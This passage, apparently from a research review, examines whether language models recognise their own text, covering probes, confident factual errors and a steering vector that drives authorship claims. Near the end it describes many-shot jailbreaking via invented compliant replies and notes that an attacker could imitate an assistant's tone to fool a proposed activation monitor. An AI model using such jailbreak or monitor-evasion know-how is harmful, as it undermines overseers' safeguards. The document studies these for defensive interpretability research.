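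A model's confidence can also become unrelated to its accuracy when it is asked who produced something. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a series of word pairs. The user supplied the second word of some pairs for the model to copy, and the model made up the second word of the others. The models then had to say where each word came from and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When the question came within the same trial, the models gave higher confidence ratings to correct answers. When it came after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, and accuracy no longer predicted confidence once the researchers controlled for other factors.

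The identity of the model was by far the best predictor of confidence. The most confident was a version of Gemma 3 27B. When it received no feedback, it attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. The model was denying authorship, not claiming it, but the result shows that a model can be very confident about a source and still be wrong. The task differs from recognising a quoted text, however, because a single word carries almost no style and the evidence of its source was in the earlier conversation.

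### Why confident claims are a harder test

A probe can use two signals to separate a model's own texts from other texts. The claim signal tracks what the model will answer about authorship, and the source signal tracks who wrote the text, whatever the model answers. If the model's answers are right more often than chance, a probe that reads only the claim signal will also beat chance, although it gives no information beyond the answer itself.

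Suppose a model reads 1,000 of its own texts and 1,000 texts by others, and confidently claims to have written 300 of its own and 100 of the others. A probe that copies the model's coming answer, giving 1 for a confident claim and 0 for anything else, has an AUROC of 0.60 over all 2,000 texts, the same as the answer itself. Among the 400 confident claims, the probe always gives 1, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe that copies the exact probability of "Yes" could stay slightly above 0.5, because its scores would still vary between the confidence threshold and 1.

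Kumaran and colleagues found a strong signal of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on the activations at the line break just after the model's answer to predict whether the model would endorse that answer. The AUROC was 0.986 over all answers and 0.958 among the wrong ones. The probe could not have been separating right from wrong among wrong answers alone, so it was predicting the model's verdict. When the researchers instead predicted which of the wrong answers the model changed would be successfully corrected, the AUROC was only 0.614. The model's stated confidence and answer probabilities did not help predict this.

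A genuine source signal can also weaken among confident claims. If a model claims texts because they use its typical phrasing, the texts by other authors that it confidently claims will tend to use that phrasing too. The probe then has to separate the model's own texts from the texts most similar to them, without the easier cases where the phrasing differs.

Looking only at confident claims can also make an irrelevant feature look useful. Suppose a model confidently claims any text that is long or contains its typical phrasing. Half of its own texts contain the phrasing, compared with a tenth of everyone else's. A fifth of the texts in each group are long, whether or not they contain the phrasing. Length is therefore unrelated to authorship across all texts. Among the confident claims, though, a third of the true ones concern long texts, compared with 71% of the false ones. A probe that reads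 only length would distinguish true from false confident claims with an AUROC of 0.69.

Such a probe would be useful because it would pick out claims the model made for a bad reason. It would not have found a source signal, though, and it would fail on a model with no preference for long texts. A high score among confident claims shows that the probe isn't simply copying the model's answer, but researchers still have to find out what it has learned.

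### How much a probe helps depends on the mix of texts

In the example above, 300 of the 400 confident claims are true, or 75%. Suppose a better probe passes 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. That leaves 240 true claims and 30 false ones, so 89% of the remaining claims are true. If only 200 of the 2,000 texts were the model's own and all the rates stayed the same, a much smaller share of the remaining claims would be true.

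| Texts by the model | Confident claims, true and false | Share true | Claims the probe passes, true and false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 2,000 | 300 and 100 | 75% | 240 and 30 | 89% |
| 200 of 2,000 | 60 and 180 | 25% | 48 and 54 | 47% |

The model and the probe are the same in both rows. The false claims outnumber the true ones in the second row because the model sees nine times as many texts by others as texts of its own. The effect of the probe is easiest to see in odds, the number of true claims for each false one:

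odds after the probe = odds before the probe × (share of true claims passed / share of false claims passed)

When a claim passes the probe, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7, whatever they were before. The odds rise from 3 to 8 in the first row and from 1/3 to 8/9 in the second. For 90% of the passed claims in the second row to be true, a probe that passes 80% of the true claims could pass only about 3% of the false ones.

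The reliability of the probe's rejections also depends on how common the model's own texts are. In the balanced test, the probe rejects 60 true claims and 70 false ones, so 54% of its rejections are right. When the model's own texts are rare, it rejects 12 true claims and 126 false ones, so 91% are right. If a researcher reports only the probe's AUROC, users can't work out any of these figures, because AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of true and false claims.

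### Confident wrong answers to factual questions

No published study seems to have tested whether activations distinguish true from false authorship claims when the model is confident in both. The closest evidence comes from research on hallucinations, which are a model's factually wrong statements. Some of these studies look only at high-confidence answers and test whether anything other than confidence distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones.

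Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first showed that language models make confident errors even on questions they can answer. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked these questions again after a harmless change to the prompt, such as an introduction in the voice of a child with a school project, and the model sometimes answered wrongly. They counted an error as certain if the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors met this criterion.

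These confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. Under two different prompts, Mistral-7B-Instruct's confident errors on one set of trivia questions overlapped by 36%, against 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain left many of these errors in place.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated questions that chat-trained models had confidently answered wrong. In 68% of cases, the models kept giving the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in chat-trained ones. The problem may grow as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that models increasingly decline questions when they are unsure. The remaining errors are therefore mostly confident ones, which measures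 of uncertainty in the output tend to miss.

A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways of catching errors on questions that the models could answer. Methods based on certainty did well overall but much worse on the confident errors, while probes on the activations did only slightly worse on them. When the researchers raised the share of confident errors in the probe's training examples to 65%, the probe beat the existing methods on those errors by 1 to 5 percentage points.

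*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) is the closest match to the test that authorship claims need. Wang had three open models calculate figures from excerpts of financial filings, and counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all produced the same figure. On the larger of two question sets, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong. Wang then compared a probe with measures from the model's output, including the probability of the answer's tokens and the probability the model gave to "True" when shown its answer and asked whether it was correct. The table gives AUROC for telling right from wrong answers on the larger set.

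| Model | Best output measure, all answers | Probe, all answers | Best output measure, confident answers | Probe, confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 | 0.786 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.705 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.657 | 0.776 | 0.624 | 0.755 |

Among confident answers, the output measures lost much of their value, while the probe lost little. The probe's lead there was 0.13 to 0.15, clearly more than chance would produce. It also beat a classifier that combined all the output measures. Ideally, an authorship probe would show the same pattern, because a probe that only copied the model's confidence would lose value along with the output measures.

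The 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B is a modest gain over what a probe can reach using only surface features of the text. In a pilot test, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.625 over all answers this way. Wang therefore uses about 0.63, rather than 0.5, as the baseline.

The other reason is that much of the signal was present before the answer. A probe that read the activations at the end of the question scored 0.70 to 0.73 among confident answers. There was no answer to read at that point, so the probe may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. That is useful for a bank, but it would not help to separate two texts on the same topic by different authors.

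A probe with this accuracy is useful for deciding which answers to check first. When Wang flagged the 5% of Qwen3-8B's confident answers that the probe scored as most suspicious, 79% were wrong, but these made up only 17% of the confident errors. Flagging 30% caught 60% of the errors, but more than half of the flagged answers were right.

### When probes fail

Some confident errors leave no trace that a probe can find. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. For example, the training data strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago, and a model can use that association to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

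To test the idea, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. They classed a wrong answer as dependent on a learned association if the block greatly changed the model's prediction. For LLaMA-3-8B, the detection methods they tried separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not depend on an association. A researcher who pooled the two kinds would get a good average and miss the failure, particularly since errors that did not depend on an association were about five times as common in the data.

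A confabulated authorship claim could be hard to detect for the same reason. If a model uses the same internal process to claim its own answers and another chatbot's, a probe that reads that process will score both claims the same.

Huang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model and did not find one. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers to see which token ranks highest at each layer. In Mistral-7B, confident right and wrong answers followed nearly the same course, and both settled only in the last 15% of the layers. They conclude that there is no early warning of a confident error. This is compatible with Wang's finding, because the logit lens shows only the top-ranked token, while a trained probe like Wang's can use any other information in the activations.

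A probe that performs well on one task may perform poorly on another. In the arithmetic problems of Goel and colleagues, probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether that error would make the final answer wrong. Likewise, a probe that separates a model's own texts from all others may be little use for telling which of the model's confident authorship claims are true. Researchers have to test it on those claims directly.

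How well a probe transfers depends on what changes between training and testing. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors under one style of prompt and tested them under another. Their accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of that of probes trained for the new style, though the questions still came from the same kind of trivia set. When Wang moved probes between two sets of financial questions, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe was usually worse than the model's own output measures on the new set. Both sets involved figures from company reports, so this was a smaller change than going from news summaries to Python code. An authorship probe that works on one kind of text should be considered a probe for only that kind until someone has tested it on others.

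### Why factual errors may be a poor guide to authorship

A language model can store a fact in its weights during training, and its activations can reflect whether it can retrieve that fact. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) asked Gemma 2 models about footballers, films, cities and songs. They trained probes on the activations just before the answer to predict whether the model could recall the fact, with an AUROC of about 0.90. The comparison was easy because a fact counted as known if most of the correct tokens were among the model's 500 likeliest predictions, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. Still, the probes could detect a real difference, because training had stored some facts more strongly than others.

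Text the model writes after training leaves no such trace in its weights. The closest exception is text published with its author's name before the model's training ended.

Wang's financial questions did not depend on stored facts, but the model could calculate the right figure from the filing in the prompt, and an error in the calculation could leave signs in the activations. With a quoted text, the model needs to know where the words came from, and that information is in neither the prompt nor the weights.

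In a factual test, the same question and answer always get the same label, because together they determine whether the answer is right. In an authorship test, the same text can be the model's own in one case and someone else's in another, while the activations are identical, so a probe couldn't separate the two cases with any amount of training data.

Authorship claims may be easier to check than factual answers in one respect. A factual answer is often a single name or number, while a long text gives the model hundreds of tokens of evidence about its author. A probe could draw on all of that evidence, including any that the model didn't use when it answered. Studies of factual errors can't settle whether the probe would still succeed when the model is confident. They do provide a fair way to test this, which is to compare the probe with the best output-only measure at a fixed level of confidence.

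## The direction in the activations that drives the claim

Later work on whether activations separate true authorship claims from false ones starts from a direction found in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). The paper extracts this direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers at one layer, from the residual stream of a small open model from 2024. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction, the model claimed nearly every text, and when they pushed the other way, it denied nearly every text. The direction clearly affects the claim, but because of how the researchers constructed it, it is much less clear that it carries information about who wrote the text.

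### What the model could recognise

The texts came from four datasets. In three of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote summaries: a few highlights of a news article (CNN), one sentence on a BBC article (XSUM), or a summary or extract of a Wikipedia article (DOLLY). In the fourth (SAD), it continued the opening of a human text from a source such as Reddit or the EU's AI Act. Each dataset had 1,000 texts, except DOLLY, which had 1,188. The researchers compared these with human texts written for the same task. For some datasets they also collected texts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and other Llama models. When they asked about authorship, they included the original article or opening and the instructions the writer had received.

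In paired presentation, Llama picked its own text over the human one more often than chance in all four datasets. This was partly because it tended to pick the longer text, and its CNN and XSUM summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, Llama lost most of its ability to tell its own writing from that of other chatbots. It could still tell its writing from people's, though usually less well than before.

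Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the preference for long texts may reflect real self-knowledge, since the model does tend to write at length, but their DOLLY results count against this. There, Llama's texts were typically only 0.71 times as long as the human ones, yet it still favoured length (r = 0.41 between a text's relative length and the model's relative confidence in having written it). Trimming the texts made it more accurate. At best, the model had learned a rule of thumb about its writing and applied it even where it was wrong.

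The individual test was harder. The researchers counted a success whenever the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human counterpart. The scores below, where chance is 50%, therefore measure how well the model ranked the two texts, not how often it claimed its own.

| Dataset | Chat model, with article and instructions | Base model, with article and instructions | Chat model, text alone |
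|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

The chat model's DOLLY scores were within the range of chance. Its XSUM scores depended on whether the article was included. Without the article, it had only a sentence of 20 to 30 words to score, and it gave the human sentence the higher probability in most pairs. With the article, the probabilities could also reflect which facts the model tends to include, and it gave its own sentence the higher probability in 61% of pairs. On SAD texts of about 400 tokens, adding the context made no difference.

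The base model performed at chance throughout. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned to recognise its style during chat training, from exposure to its own output. That fits the results, but a base model has also had no training in answering questions or speaking as a particular assistant, so it might distinguish the two kinds of text but have no way to connect either with the word "you".

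### A clue the model did not use

The model could have done much better by relying on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token))

A model's own writing is usually more predictable to it than other people's. Choosing the text with lower perplexity would have correctly identified Llama's writing in 99% of the SAD pairs, each of which matched a Llama continuation with a human one. The same rule would have been right for 80% of the CNN pairs, 64% of the DOLLY pairs and 54% of the XSUM pairs.

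The model did not follow this rule. In the comparisons with human texts, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's relative confidence was between −0.04 and 0.06. The largest correlation for any author was 0.16, but in the wrong direction, since the model slightly favoured the less predictable text. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the model was not using perplexity, even though doing so would have made it more accurate in most comparisons. Their test covers only the average over a whole text. Asvin G. and Lindsey later studied how surprise at single tokens affects a model's uncertainty about the next one.

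A true claim of authorship can therefore be poorly grounded even when strong evidence is available. Llama computed probabilities that would have identified the SAD texts it had written almost perfectly, but its verdicts hardly depended on them.

### Building the vector

To find out what the verdicts did depend on, Ackerman and Panickssery compared activations from two kinds of correct answer.

1. They selected 734 pairs, each with one text by Llama and one by a person, in which the model had judged both texts correctly and with high confidence in individual presentation.
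2. They asked about these texts again with a forced choice, such as "A) Someone else" or "B) Me". They varied the wording and balanced which letter stood for the model. It answered correctly about 68% of the time.
3. They kept the 290 pairs in which it was right about both texts.
4. At each layer, they recorded the residual stream over the last ten tokens and subtracted the average for human texts from the average for the model's own.
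5. They removed any part of the result that merely reflected the format of the answer, and scaled what was left to a length of 1.

For the fifth step, they gave the model simple prompts that told it to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" or "Someone". The differences in activation between these answers formed a "nuisance" direction n. If n has a length of 1, the corrected vector is

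v′ = v − (v · n) n

where v · n measures how far v points along n.

The 68% in the second step is low, given that the model had already judged all of these texts correctly and confidently. Changing the form of the question reversed many of those judgments, so the model's confidence under one wording was a poor guide to its answer under another. If the model judged each text once in the new format, the figures imply that it gave both texts the same verdict in about 57% of the pairs, claiming both or denying both.

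The most promising vector came from the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and had its strongest effect at layer 16 of 32. To see what it might represent, the researchers used the Tuned Lens, a method that translates activations at a middle layer into the tokens they make more likely. One end of the direction gave tokens such as "my", "I" and "match", and the other gave "their", "different" and "other".

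### Steering the claim

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations h:

h′ = h + m × v

Positive steering at layers 14 to 16, with m between 3 and 6, made the model claim authorship essentially 100% of the time, and negative steering made it deny authorship just as reliably. This held whether Llama or a person had written the text. Larger values of m could work less well. With m at 10 in layer 16, the model claimed to have written about 80% of the human texts in one test set, compared with about 35% without steering.

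A vector that promoted only the word "yes" could produce the same result, so the researchers steered the model during an unrelated yes/no task about recognising a person's name. Positive steering at layer 16 did not affect those answers. Strong negative steering had a modest effect. The researchers suggest that the opposite of "self" in this direction is "not self", which overlaps with negation in general.

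The effect also appeared in free-form answers. When asked who had written a news passage about election lawsuits, the unsteered model guessed a journalist. With positive steering, it said it had written the passage itself.

Steering worked less consistently when the researchers reversed the question, telling the model that they thought someone else had written a text and asking whether it agreed. The steered model disagreed when "No" was option A, but when "Yes" was option A, steering could not overcome the model's bias towards "Yes". The vector also retained some preference for the letter A. When asked for the Roman numeral for one, the steered model chose "A) V" over "B) I". But when the options were "A) I am not the author" and "B) The author is myself", it chose B, so the content of the options mattered more than the letter. These are single examples, but they show that the fifth step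 did not remove everything related to answer format.

Other examples suggest that the direction concerns identity more broadly, not just whether the model wrote a text. Positive steering led the model to say it was Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot, and negative steering led it to deny being Llama. But steering did not make it take credit for everything, since it still gave a neutral answer when asked which AI assistant was best.

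### Removing the direction

Steering can push a model into a state that it never reaches by itself, so it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. For that, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector from the residual stream just before the answer:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

At layer 16, this reduced authorship claims by 50% to 60%, from about half of all texts to under 30%, on three datasets. It had no effect on the unrelated tasks or on the base model. At later layers, it did not change the claims, which suggests that the model's answer was already determined by then. The chat model relies on this direction when it claims to have written a text, but the remaining claims must have had some other cause.

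The reported rate combines the model's own texts with human ones, so it doesn't show whether removing the direction cut true claims more than false ones. If it cut both equally, the direction would mostly carry a readiness to claim authorship, whereas a larger cut in true claims would mean that it also carries evidence of authorship.

### Colouring the text

The researchers next added the layer-16 vector to every token of the text being judged, at every layer, without intervening on the answer. They call this colouring. In individual presentation, it raised or lowered the rate at which the model claimed authorship, depending on the vector's sign. The model might simply have copied the vector from the text to the point where it answers, where the vector was already known to produce a claim.

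The paired version is harder to explain that way, because the model had to answer "1" or "2", and neither number means "mine". Colouring one of the two texts still changed which one the model chose as its own, so the model must have associated the vector with a particular text and used the association to choose.

This shows that the model can treat the direction as a mark of its own writing, but not that it normally relies on the direction much when reading. To test that, the researchers removed the vector from the tokens of the texts without adding anything. When texts were presented individually, this lowered the model's probability for the correct answer in 55.6% of SAD trials and 58.1% of trials on a fifth dataset, QA, which contains questions and answers from the website Quora. If the vector had been irrelevant, the probability would have fallen in about half the trials. The effect was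 smaller when texts were presented in pairs, at 52.9% for SAD, which was within the range of chance, and 55.9% for QA. So the direction carries some information that the model uses when reading, but most of the information it uses must come from other parts of the activations. Ackerman and Panickssery expected this, since a vector built from a few hundred short texts could hardly capture everything about a writing style.

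### Author and answer varied together

The vector comes from two of the four possible combinations of author and answer.

| | The model claims the text | The model denies the text |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it | Used to build the vector | Left out |
| A person wrote it | Left out | Used to build the vector |

In every case that went into the vector, the model's own text came with a claim and the human text came with a denial. Suppose that reading its own text adds a pattern s to the model's activations, and that being about to claim a text adds a pattern c. For simplicity, suppose also that the two patterns just add up. The vector is then

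v = (s + c) − 0 = s + c

Here s is a source signal and c is a claim signal, and no analysis of these 290 pairs can separate them. The omitted cases could. Own texts that the model claims differ from own texts that it denies only by c, and true claims differ from false ones only by s:

true claim − false claim = (s + c) − c = s

An auditor needs s to know which claims to believe. If c is much larger than s, v will be high for true and false claims alike. The false claims needed for this comparison were not rare, since the unsteered model claimed about 35% of the human texts in one test set. G. found that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, claims summaries by its base version about as confidently as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery do not report, in the main results or the appendices, how strongly their vector was active in confident mistakes.

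Other measurements suggest that the vector is mainly a claim signal at the token where the model answers. In the chat model, the correlation between the vector's activation at that token and the probability of a claim rose steeply between layers 14 and 16 and then stayed high. This did not happen in the base model.

Averaged over all tokens and layers, however, the layer-16 vector was slightly more active for the model's own texts than for human ones, by 0.0054 on SAD and 0.0061 on QA. These differences are clearly not due to chance. They also appeared in the base model, where activation was unrelated to the answer, so they can't just be a by-product of an upcoming claim of authorship. This is evidence that the activation depends on a text's source, at least on whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. The base model's failure to recognise its writing therefore doesn't show that its activations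 were the same for both kinds of text.

Some of this average activation was related to the chat model's answer even when the author stayed the same.

| Dataset | Own texts: activation and probability of a claim | Human texts: activation and probability of a denial |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 0.108 | −0.125 |
| QA | 0.154 | −0.141 |

In all four cases, the model was more likely to claim texts that activated the vector more. The last column has negative signs because, for human texts, the correlation is with the probability of denying authorship. Every text within a case had the same kind of author, so true authorship can't explain these correlations. The vector's activation must also depend on something that makes the model more likely to claim a text, whoever wrote it.

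All four correlations are statistically significant but weak, and the largest accounts for about 2% of the variation in the model's answers. If activation and confidence both followed a bell curve, the average activation would separate the texts the model was more inclined to claim from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57. This AUROC measures how well the activation predicts the model's answer, not how well it separates true confident claims from false ones.

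So the vector is a mixture. Near the answer, it mostly carries the claim signal. Across the rest of the prompt, it carries a faint source signal and a faint tendency towards one answer or the other. G. likewise describes the vector as a cause of self-claims, and says that finding it left open how the model identifies its own text.

The header experiments of Li and colleagues avoid one part of this problem because they keep the text the same. The researchers also created authorship claims by giving a user's message the activation values of the model's own turn. Editing eight directions per layer closed between 9% and 126% of the gap in the rate of "you", depending on the set-up. The edits did not affect answers to questions about the message's content. However, these directions reflect the header of the turn, so they don't help with texts that a user quotes, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's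 test. Separating the source signal from the claim requires comparing cases with different authors but the same answer. Training a classifier on who really wrote each text is a step towards this, and *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that simple linear boundaries can separate authorship in a model's activations.

### What activates the vector

The texts that most strongly activated the vector read like typical chatbot output. One reassured the reader about regaining control of their personal life, and another praised people who donate socks. Rude forum posts, a technical passage about computing research and a discussion of lighting a plaque were at the opposite end. Ackerman and Panickssery note that the first group resembles what chat training encourages a model to write, while the second resembles what it discourages.

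A warm, helpful tone helps distinguish Llama's texts from an irritable Reddit user's, but is much less useful for distinguishing them from those of another chatbot with similar training. This fits the model's poor results against other chatbots once text lengths were equal. Because the vector responds to tone, the model should also tend to claim that it wrote a kind letter by a person and deny that it wrote a dry technical report of its own.

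It is uncertain how far the same direction applies to other kinds of writing. The researchers built a separate vector from each dataset, and those from the three sets of summaries were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the summary vectors and the vector from the SAD continuations was only about 0.5. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0, so the vectors still have something in common. The shared part could be just the claim signal, since the researchers asked nearly the same question every time, and the part that reflects style may change with the type of text.

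### The vector as a warning system

Ackerman and Panickssery propose two uses for the vector but test neither. The first is a defence against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which a user fills the prompt with invented replies that show the model complying with harmful requests. Adding the vector to the tokens the model writes and subtracting it from those it reads might keep the model from treating the invented replies as its own. This is plausible because subtracting the vector in the colouring experiments made the model less likely to claim a text. But the model may imitate the invented replies even if it doesn't believe it wrote them.

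The second proposal is a warning system. An operator would monitor how active the vector is on a text, without altering it, as a sign of whether the model "knows" that it or a person is speaking. This would not require asking the model anything. If the operator also kept a log of what the model generated, high activity on text that the log attributes to a user would suggest that the model may be mistaking that text for its own. A signal that tracks the model's claim of authorship suits this purpose, because the log already shows who wrote the text.

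Without a log, we would have to rely on the vector to identify the true author, and the steering experiments show why that is risky. Raising the vector's value in the activations while the model read human texts made it claim to have written nearly all of them. An alarm that treated high values near the answer as evidence of authorship would have accepted all of those claims. Measuring the vector at the text's own tokens would avoid just repeating the model's answer, but the signal there is weak and depends on tone, which an attacker can imitate by writing like a friendly assistant.

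## Authorship information that the model's answer leaves unused

The direction that drives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's authorship claims is one of thousands in its activations, and the researchers who found it started from the model's own answers. Other researchers have since trained classifiers to predict who actually wrote each text, regardless of the model's answer. In the most striking case, a classifier using Qwen3-8B's activations was correct for 99.5% of texts, while the model's own answers were correct for 46%.

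Suppose a model is asked whether it wrote a text, and its activations just before it answers consist of only two numbers, a and b. The number a measures how well written the text is, and b is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it didn't. If the model answers "yes" whenever a is above 0.5, its answers depend only on quality, even though a probe that reads b can identify the model's own text every time.

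Any evidence of authorship in a text's wording must also be in the activations, because different texts almost always produce different activations and an algorithm can reconstruct the exact input from them. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read this evidence, but not that the model uses it. In the example, setting b to 0 would make the probe fail without changing any of the model's answers. To find out whether a model relies on a signal, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the model's claims change with it.

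### Separate regions for own and foreign text

In *Cognitive Surgery* (2025, later retitled), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tried to explain why models do so badly at recognizing their own writing when shown a single text. They took questions on subjects such as finance, medicine and law from a collection that already contained answers by human experts and ChatGPT, and had three open models answer them too: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They then showed each model one answer at a time, asked whether the answer was its own, and recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt.

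On average, these activations were similar regardless of author. The cosine similarity between Qwen's activations for its own texts and those for other authors' ranged from 0.94 for people to 0.98 for DeepSeek. The researchers therefore looked for directions that were prominent in one group and less so in the other.

1. They stacked the activations for the model's own texts as the rows of a matrix, H, and did the same for the other author's texts.
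2. They applied singular value decomposition to each matrix, which rewrites it as H = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions at right angles to each other, and Σ ranks them by how much of the group's activations lies along each.
3. They kept the top 64 directions from each group. Each set of 64 spans a subspace, which they call a territory.
4. For a new text with activations h, they measured how much of h lies within each territory and chose the author with the larger value.

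They call this amount the projection energy:

E(own) = ‖V(own)ᵀ h‖  and  E(other) = ‖V(other)ᵀ h‖

If each territory has only one direction, with (1, 0) as the own direction and (0, 1) as the other, then an h of (3, 4) has energies of 3 and 4, respectively. The rule therefore assigns the text to the other author.

The table gives accuracies from the paper's first version. The first number in each cell is the accuracy of the model's own answers, and the second is the accuracy after the researchers applied their method.

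| Other author | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46.2% → 99.5% | 45.0% → 67.3% | 63.6% → 98.3% |
| ChatGPT | 32.9% → 94.3% | 50.0% → 76.1% | 38.2% → 95.0% |
| Qwen | – | 49.7% → 63.5% | 45.4% → 86.3% |
| Llama | 31.9% → 65.7% | – | 48.0% → 72.5% |
| DeepSeek | 46.7% → 73.5% | 50.0% → 60.0% | – |
| Reported average | 39.40% → 83.25% | 48.68% → 66.19% | 48.79% → 88.01% |

(Llama's four improved scores actually average 66.69%, so the reported figure may be a slip.)

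The second number in each cell measures the classifier, not the model. After the classifier reached a verdict, the researchers forced the model to print it by pushing the final activations towards the matching word:

h′ = h + 100 × d

Here d is the direction in the output layer that raises the probability of the chosen answer. An edit this strong would make the model give a randomly chosen answer just as reliably. The edit also does not show whether the model normally uses its territories, because it changes the activations along the direction for an answer rather than the directions that distinguish the authors. Removing the territories and asking the model again would be a better test.

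Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. With equal numbers of texts by the model and texts by others, guessing would score 50%, but Qwen scored 31.9% against Llama. If every reply was a clear "yes" or "no", reversing all of Qwen's answers would have given 68.1%, slightly better than the classifier's 65.7%. Alternatively, the scoring, which used only the generated text, may have counted unclear replies as wrong. Either way, the 34-point gain exaggerates how much hidden information the classifier found in this case. The comparison with human text doesn't have this problem, because reversing Qwen's answers there would have given only about 54%.

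The territories may matter less than the method's name suggests. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that compares h with the average activations for each author and picks the closer one. For Qwen, this rule was right 80.4% of the time on average, only three points below the full method. The averages therefore contain most of the information, even though they are very similar across authors.

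The scores also depend on which model reads the texts. The classifier scored 86.3% at distinguishing Qwen's texts from DeepSeek's when it used DeepSeek's activations, but 73.5% when it used Qwen's. The texts therefore contain more evidence of authorship than the lower score reflects. A different classifier or layer might have found more of it in Qwen's activations.

### Does the output layer lose the information?

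Zhou and colleagues call the unexpressed ability "implicit territorial awareness" and blame the model's last step for hiding it. In that step, the output layer multiplies the final activations by a large table of weights to give each token in the vocabulary a score, z. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j)

They argue that the probabilities contain far less information about the right answer than the activations do. In their account, information is lost because softmax has no inverse and because the weight matrix has limited rank, so it can pass on only a limited number of independent directions.

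Softmax loses very little, however. Taking logarithms recovers the difference between any two scores:

z_i − z_j = log P(token i) − log P(token j)

Softmax turns token scores into probabilities and loses only a constant added to every score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 7, 6 and 5, but scores of 2, 1 and 1 do not. Softmax would therefore remove the scores' information about authorship only if authorship raised or lowered every token's score by the same amount.

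The limited rank of the weights also loses little information. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the list of activations has numbers, so the output layer produces more scores than it receives activations. Unless some direction in the activations changes every score equally or not at all, the full set of probabilities determines the activations exactly. A model's possible outputs occupy a subspace whose size reflects the length of its activation list, and *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* uses this to estimate a length of about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The paper also reports that one full output is enough to identify the model that computed it.

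Some loss is still possible in practice, because the output layer may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, uses singular value decomposition of the output layer's weights to split the activations into a part for linguistic expression and a part for internal reasoning. If authorship information lay mainly in directions with little effect on the scores, it would change the probabilities only slightly, and rounding could erase some of it. Showing that this happens would require evidence about where the authorship information lies.

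A much larger loss comes from reading only two tokens. The choice between "Yes" and "No" depends on a single number:

log(P(Yes) / P(No)) = (w_yes − w_no) · h + constant

The vectors w_yes and w_no are the output layer's weights for the two words. Of the thousands of directions in h, only w_yes − w_no affects the choice between them. Authorship information at right angles to that direction, like b in the example above, does not affect the answer, though it can change the probabilities of other words. On this account, the output layer works correctly, but the earlier layers have not moved the evidence into the direction that decides the answer. That would also explain why fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 so much better at recognising their own summaries.

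To support their explanation, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities for texts by different authors, using a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The differences were clear when the model read the text alone and fell sharply when it also read the question about authorship. But they would probably fall even if no information were lost. Many continuations are possible after a plain text, and the likely ones depend on its subject, whereas after a yes/no question nearly all of the probability goes to the same few words, so the distributions look alike by this measure.

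Researchers could settle the matter by training the same classifier separately on the final activations, on the scores for the whole vocabulary, and on only the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores. Accuracy should already fall with the vocabulary scores if the information is lost where Zhou and colleagues say it is, but only with the Yes/No gap if the model simply doesn't use the information.

### Own summaries against human ones

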